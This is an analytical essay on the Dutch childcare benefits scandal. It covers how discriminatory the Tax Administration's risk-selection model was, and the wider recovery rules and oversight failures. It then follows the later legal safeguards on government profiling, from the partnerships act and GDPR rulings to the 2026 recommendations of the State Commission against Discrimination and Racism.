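The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio is not quite the same as "times more likely", which compares the chances themselves. For all the checks together in 2014, the odds were 21.38 to 78.62 for people of foreign descent and 11.03 to 88.97 for people of Dutch descent, which gives an odds ratio of 2.19. The ratio of the two percentages is 1.9. For rare events the two measures almost coincide, because the chance of the event not happening is close to 100 per cent in both groups. "Eight times more likely" is therefore a fair description of the figure for the risk model, but the same wording exaggerates the difference when an event is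 common.

NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reported that parents of foreign descent were "up to two times more likely" to face a check, and also that the model selected them eight times as often. Both figures are right. The lower one combines all four kinds of check, and it is lower because final-award checks, which had the smallest gap, affected far more people than the others.

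The Institute also illustrated the gaps by imagining two groups of equal size. Under the high benefit rule of 2018, which had an odds ratio of 3.52, 78 of every 100 people selected would have been of foreign descent. For the CAF team in 2014, the figure was 94. According to an account of the study published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Institute considered a shift of more than 25 points from an even split to be significant.

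The data on the label are the least reliable. Officials recorded it in free-text notes, which the Institute had to search for keywords, so it may have missed some people and wrongly included others. The gap is large enough that these errors are unlikely to account for all of it, unless officials wrote their notes very differently for the two groups.

The Institute did not study what caused the gaps. The gaps remained when the researchers compared people with the same type of childcare, of the same sex or with similar numbers of children. But the published comparisons do not adjust for income or single parenthood, and the model selected heavily on both. The odds ratio of 8.39 therefore measures how unequally the model selected people, not the effect of the nationality indicator. Some of that inequality could have come from income and household composition.

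Dutch equal treatment law does not require complainants to separate these effects. The Institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages a protected group. The benefits service then had to prove in each case that the difference was unrelated to descent or was justified. The Institute treated the difference as one of race, which in Dutch law includes descent. The Data Protection Authority, applying privacy law, had found discrimination by nationality but not by race.

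### Was the algorithm a minor cause?

The scandal began before the model existed. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the Tax Administration often made mistakes and wrongly reclaimed money in the late 2000s. It traces the root causes to a political climate hostile to immigrants and people on benefits. Officials were already applying all-or-nothing recovery. Iris van Domselaar, a professor of legal philosophy, said in a University of Amsterdam interview that AI played an important role, but that "without AI similar problems could have occurred". Amnesty, the model's best-known critic, also calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

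The model's selections seem to account for only part of the harm. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for rent or childcare benefit, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. That is about a fifth of the roughly 26,000 parents usually counted as victims when the cabinet fell, and by June 2021 some 42,000 people had come forward. The fact that the model selected those 5,500 people does not prove that its selection led to their debts. In 2014 the model selected only about one in eight of the recipients of foreign descent who faced any of the four kinds of check.

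Unequal treatment also occurred without a self-learning algorithm. The widest gap in treatment came from the CAF team, whose investigators routinely requested nationality data and sometimes searched for particular nationalities. The high benefit rule used no risk score, yet it selected people of foreign descent more than five times as often as others. Officials often used a crude threshold to assign the intent or gross negligence label. According to Amnesty, they gave it by default, without further verification, to alleged fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label, and a later sample suggested that it was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases.

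Human and automated selection overlapped, however. The benefits service added the model's scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped to launch CAF investigations, and used them to choose addresses for the LSI's neighbourhood projects. Counting only the claims that the model sent for manual review therefore understates its influence. PwC concluded in June 2023 that sharing the scores with other agencies had not directly led to benefits being reduced or stopped. This suggests that the neighbourhood projects did limited damage, but it does not show what effect the scores had inside the benefits service.

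For the 2024 government study, researchers compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks. They found no sign that officials had treated people more harshly because the model had selected them. Officials had telephoned the parent or another party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They marked people for special handling in future more often when the model had selected them, but this rarely led to further action.

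This is useful evidence about the review stage, with some weaknesses. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. For childcare benefit, the researchers compared the model's cases with those from the high benefit rule, which also selected people as high risks, so officials could have been equally harsh to both groups. The researchers did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone, which is the stage where nationality came in. The reviewers found no nationality data in the files they examined, so an official could have handled a claim without regard to nationality after the model had used it to select the parent.

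The model affected who faced a check, while the recovery rules determined how much a small mistake could cost once an official found it. Discriminatory selection would still have been unlawful under fairer rules, but for many parents it would have meant a delay and a modest correction. The existing rules would still have ruined families if the model had been fairer, though the harm would have fallen less disproportionately on people who were poor or had come from abroad. The ministry accepted much of this in 2022, when it acknowledged that a higher chance of a check could mean a higher chance of disproportionate harm.

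The coalition was therefore right that the analyses were opaque and discriminatory, but the scandal is a poor example of secret data analysis alone ruining people. Wisman's own argument holds up better, because his complaint about punishing honest mistakes does not depend on the algorithm. His point about correlation also applies to the high benefit rule and the €3,000 threshold, neither of which needed a self-learning model. In both cases officials treated a large sum of money as a sign of risk or guilt, when it often meant only that a family was poor or needed a lot of childcare.

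## Who does Wisman hold responsible, and which safeguards have followed?

Wisman puts much of the blame on lawmakers. He says parliament approved vague laws, ministers and officials then chose the data and risk profiles themselves, and nobody independent checked them. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry agrees with him about parliament but also blames others. The government has since accepted several of the safeguards he asks for, though mostly as conditions set by the privacy regulator rather than limits written into law.

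### Vague laws and weak control

No member of either house voted against the SyRI law of 2014. In *The SyRI Victory*, Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) contrasted this with the objections of the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which expected the law to expand the government's powers and leave officials as much discretion as possible.

Wisman told the Asser Institute that the law relied on vague words such as "necessity" and "safeguards". Officials could decide which data to collect and could analyse them with secret models. He called this an "unparalleled expansion of power". The court later agreed with him about the data, but not about the law's purposes.

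He found the same fault in the plan to profile addresses in the population register. The draft rules let the interior minister add almost any new category of data, as long as the minister's task required it, and set no separate limit for sensitive data. The minister could also add to the list of factors that made up a profile. In Platform Burgerrechten's response, Wisman argued that such an intrusion into private life needs tighter limits in higher legislation, so that people can foresee what the state will do with their data.

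The 2024 inquiry was harsher about parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), MPs approved badly made laws, failed to repair them and helped to drive the tougher line on fraud. One example is a 2013 law on social security fraud. According to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Council of State advised the cabinet to use the word "fraud" only for deceit that could be presumed intentional. The cabinet instead equated fraud with any culpable failure to provide information, so mistakes counted too. That report is by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (State Commission against Discrimination and Racism), which the government set up in 2022, partly because of the childcare benefits scandal.

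Wisman says less about the courts and money. The inquiry found that administrative judges knew of harrowing cases and ignored them. It also found that budget cuts had given agencies a perverse incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none, in the hope of recovering benefits.

The inquiry also concluded that officials had often ignored existing legal limits. This is a problem for Wisman's emphasis on vague laws, since a precise law does little if nobody enforces it. But it strengthens his other complaint, that nobody independent was checking the executive.

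In *System failure in the digital welfare state*, Bouwmeester (2023) distinguishes the control parliament exercises while making a law from later control by parliament and the courts. A court eventually made up for parliament's failure over SyRI, but in the benefits scandal the courts made parliament's failure worse for years by upholding all-or-nothing recovery.

Bouwmeester compares the Dutch scandal with others abroad. An automated system in Michigan produced 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud, and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme subjected about 470,000 people to wrongful debt collection. Norway's welfare agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments under national rules that broke European law. Bouwmeester argues that weak control by parliaments and courts helped such failures start and continue. The Norwegian case is the closest to the Dutch all-or-nothing recovery, because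 the fault lay in the rules themselves.

### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

After SyRI, the coalition turned to the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), which it called "Super SyRI". The act gives four existing partnerships a legal basis for pooling and analysing their members' data:

- the Care and Safety Houses, which deal with complex problems that cut across care and criminal justice;
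- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which work against organised crime;
- the Infobox for Criminal and Unexplained Wealth;
- the Financial Expertise Centre, which concentrates on abuse of the financial system.

Private companies such as banks can take part in some of the exchanges. The LSI, which ran the neighbourhood projects, is not one of the four.

The lower house adopted the bill on 17 December 2020, the day a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on the benefits scandal. In January 2021 the coalition urged the Senate to reconsider, saying, "This proposal legitimises the modus operandi that led to the benefits affair," according to Privacy First's *SyRI coalition to Senate*. Under the bill, partners would exchange suspicions and entire blacklists as well as facts, and coordinate action against the people on those lists.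 Ministers would decide afterwards, in lower regulations, which data the partners could use, who could see them and how to analyse them. The government had also proposed replacing the principle of "no, unless" with "yes, provided" when agencies process personal data, which the coalition said reversed purpose limitation.

The comparison fits the way suspicions spread in the scandal, when marks in the fraud register FSV reached the Tax Administration's debt collectors. It fits the debts less well, because the WGS does not change how agencies recover benefits. The government also meant the law mainly for organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases. The claim that the WGS legalised the method behind the scandal is therefore too strong, unless "method" means only the sharing of suspicions.

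A second letter, in February 2022, was about the partnerships' past. According to Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*, the four partnerships had worked for years without legislation of their own, and the coalition accused the government of starting intrusive practices as trials and legalising them once they were established. SyRI had followed the same path. The Data Protection Authority had advised the Senate in November 2021 to reject the bill, warning of "Kafkaesque conditions for large numbers of people".

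On 11 June 2024, the day of the Senate debate, Wisman warned in Privacy First's *'Big Brother law' dangerous recipe for series of new benefits scandals* that people would end up on blacklists without a court being involved, often through no fault of their own. They would then be known to agencies and companies as criminals or fraudsters, "without being able to defend ...". The coalition added that partners could together block a bank account or refuse a licence, which it likened to a "covert criminal conviction". Wisman's statement did not name anyone whom the four partnerships had harmed, perhaps because of secrecy, so his claim remains a warning.

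The government presented the law as setting strict conditions for work already under way. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law would also prevent information from becoming fragmented and clarify what the partners should do with it. The first point is a serious answer to the coalition, because rejecting the bill would not in itself have ended the information sharing. The Data Protection Authority also accepted that fighting serious organised crime can require deep intrusions into privacy.

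In the debate recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, Senator Arie Griffioen of the farmers' party BBB said people might learn too late, or never, that the government had linked data about them, and that this reminded him of the benefits scandal. He asked the minister to have an independent administrative body approve serious intrusions in advance, except in urgent cases. He accepted the minister's argument that sending every such case to a court would be unworkable.

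The Senate passed the bill later that month. Computable reports that the new governing parties, including BBB, voted for it, as did the Christian Democrats, the liberal D66 and several smaller parties. The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, had overcome D66's doubts about how the law would work in practice.

By then the government had narrowed its power to create new partnerships. Under an amending act published in the Staatsblad (2024), the official bulletin of laws, it can create one by decree only when it cannot wait for a law, and it must then send parliament a bill as soon as possible. The coalition had already objected to the use of decrees in 2022, because a partnership could start work before parliament had voted on it.

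The law also requires partners to notify people when exchanging their data. It allows exceptions, which the minister promised would not become the norm. The coalition's statement that people are not informed was therefore too broad, but the value of the safeguard depends on how often partners use the exceptions. The WGS and its detailed decree took effect on 1 March 2025 (Staatsblad, 2025).

### The safeguards Wisman asks for

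Wisman does not want to ban all government profiling. Hendrickx and Wisman wrote that it is "difficult to reject this sort of practice outright", because much depends on an agency's duties and safeguards. In the interview and the response on the population register, he asked for:

- precise limits in legislation on the data and profiles a minister may use;
- notice to the people a profile flags, with the reasons;
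- fixed periods for deleting the resulting lists, including entries that nobody checks;
- protection against the use of those lists for other purposes;
- help with forms, and records that catch errors before they lead to punishment.

For the last of these, he took up a suggestion from Carsten Herstel, a director at the social affairs ministry, that the government be alerted when a homeowner receives rent benefit. An official could then correct the payment before a large debt built up. This would require comparing property records with benefit records, so Wisman must accept some linking of data. He objects to open-ended searches whose rules are secret and whose results officials use to punish people.

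### Human review of automated selection

A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice raised the question whether Dutch agencies needed a specific law before they let software choose whom to check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. National law can allow exceptions, but the general Dutch exception for automated decisions does not cover those based on profiling.

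The ruling concerned Schufa, a German credit agency. Banks almost always refused a loan when Schufa's score was too low, so the EU's Court of Justice treated the score as the decision, even though a bank employee formally made the choice. In March 2024 the Dutch state's lawyers advised that selecting someone for an extra tax check probably fell under the same ban. Çapkurt (2025) points out in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that no sector had a law permitting such profiling. The advice therefore called all risk profiling by public bodies into question.

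The Data Protection Authority came to the opposite conclusion in October 2024. It said agencies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions:

1. The agency has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. The selection has consequences only after meaningful human review.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the agency passes the result to others.
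5. The people concerned can find out about the profiling, at the latest when they receive a decision that it prompted.

In December 2024 the cabinet adopted this view. In *Reactie advies AP inzake geautomatiseerde selectietechnieken*, the three responsible state secretaries, Szabó, Struycken and van Oostenbruggen (2024), concluded that agencies already had the legal basis they needed. They promised to check whether some selection tools complied with the advice, but declined to compile the list of possibly illegal algorithms parliament had requested. They argued that a separate list would take up scarce staff and that agencies were already entering algorithms in a public register.

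The conditions address several failings of the childcare benefits model. Selection by that model could delay a new claimant's money before any human had looked at the claim. The reviewing official did not know why the model had selected the claim, whereas the regulator expects the reviewer to check whether the assumption behind a selection holds in that case. The way FSV marks followed people between departments would have been hard to reconcile with the fourth condition. The fifth gives people some of the notice Wisman wants, but he asks for precise legislation, and the conditions are a regulator's interpretation of the law.

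Çapkurt, who had earlier analysed the SyRI judgment with Schuurmans, thinks the regulator misread the GDPR. Preventing discrimination and being open are separate duties that do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. After *Schufa*, that depends on how strongly the score influences the person who receives it. In Çapkurt's view, the regulator put too much weight on whether that person understands the algorithm, since an official can understand a score and still follow it every time. If the score alone determines whether an investigation takes place, the choice to investigate may itself fall under the ban.

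Çapkurt also criticises the regulator for overlooking the right to private life. Even profiling that the GDPR permits may need a precise legal basis under the European Convention on Human Rights, as the SyRI judgment had shown. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2017, after tax inspectors used police photographs of number plates to check drivers' mileage records. It held that public bodies' general duty to supply tax information was not a precise enough legal basis for this use. The argument supports Wisman's demand for statutory limits, and the cabinet's conclusion that no legal basis is missing does not answer it.

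### Testing algorithms or ending profiling

*Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a consultation draft by the MPs Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, would require government bodies to test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination. The draft, which dates from September 2025 or later, prescribes both a statistical and a qualitative test. Agencies would have to publish the results in the algorithm register and mention them in letters to the people concerned. Six Dijkstra had earlier warned the Tweede Kamer that the WGS could lead to a repeat of the benefits scandal's errors.

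The draft bill is partly a response to a gap in the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems whose rules come entirely from people. Of 273 high-impact algorithms at 14 ministries, only 13 count as high-risk AI under that act. The act can miss tools like the population register profiles, which the government defended as simple decision rules drawn up by people. The bill would provide much of the notice Wisman wants and a discrimination test for profiles, but a profile that passes could still flag many innocent people.

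In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling, going further than Hendrickx and Wisman had in 2020. It argued that models trained on past checks reproduce past bias, that people often do not know an agency has profiled them, and that evidence of added value is often missing. It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone. If the government continued profiling, it would have to show that its methods did not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and keep monitoring them. Privacy First (2026), a member of the SyRI coalition, drew MPs' attention to the advice before a debate that month.

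The commission also described a dispute among the people drafting a national standard for profiling algorithms. The majority thought indirect distinctions by race could in theory be objectively justified. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete replied that no such justification exists in practice in government risk profiling.

The case for risk selection is that agencies cannot check every claim. The Tax Administration and the benefits service process millions of tax returns and benefits a year, and Çapkurt notes that staff shortages make it impossible to do this entirely by hand. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrong, a model flags 6,100 claims and catches 1,200 of the wrong ones. A random sample of 6,100 would contain only about 122 wrong claims, and officials would have to review about 60,000 randomly chosen claims to find 1,200.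 But officials who rely on a profile may check the same groups repeatedly, while random checks spread the burden evenly.

Between April and August 2023, Amsterdam tested an algorithm called the Smart Check on 1,582 applications for social assistance, aiming to get the benefits of selection without the harm. The algorithm flagged 408 for closer examination. According to Çapkurt, the application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out, which nobody did. Staff used a checklist to decide whether a flagged application needed further investigation. The algorithm was better than the manual process at identifying applications worth investigating, but the city abandoned it because it could not rule out bias. Çapkurt objects that no one can ever rule out bias completely, so the city should have asked how much was acceptable. The pilot is evidence that profiling can work, but it also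 shows that taking safeguards seriously demands a lot of an agency.

The commission repeated its call in its final report on 8 June 2026. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, responded that day by urging public bodies to sign up for a test for discrimination in their own work, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). Two days later the MP Sandra Beckerman proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), asking the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling.

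In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Minister Heerma (2026) postponed a substantive answer, telling the Senate on 10 July that the cabinet would address profiling in its response to the final report. On 14 October, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties was still discussing the timetable for that response in its *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026).
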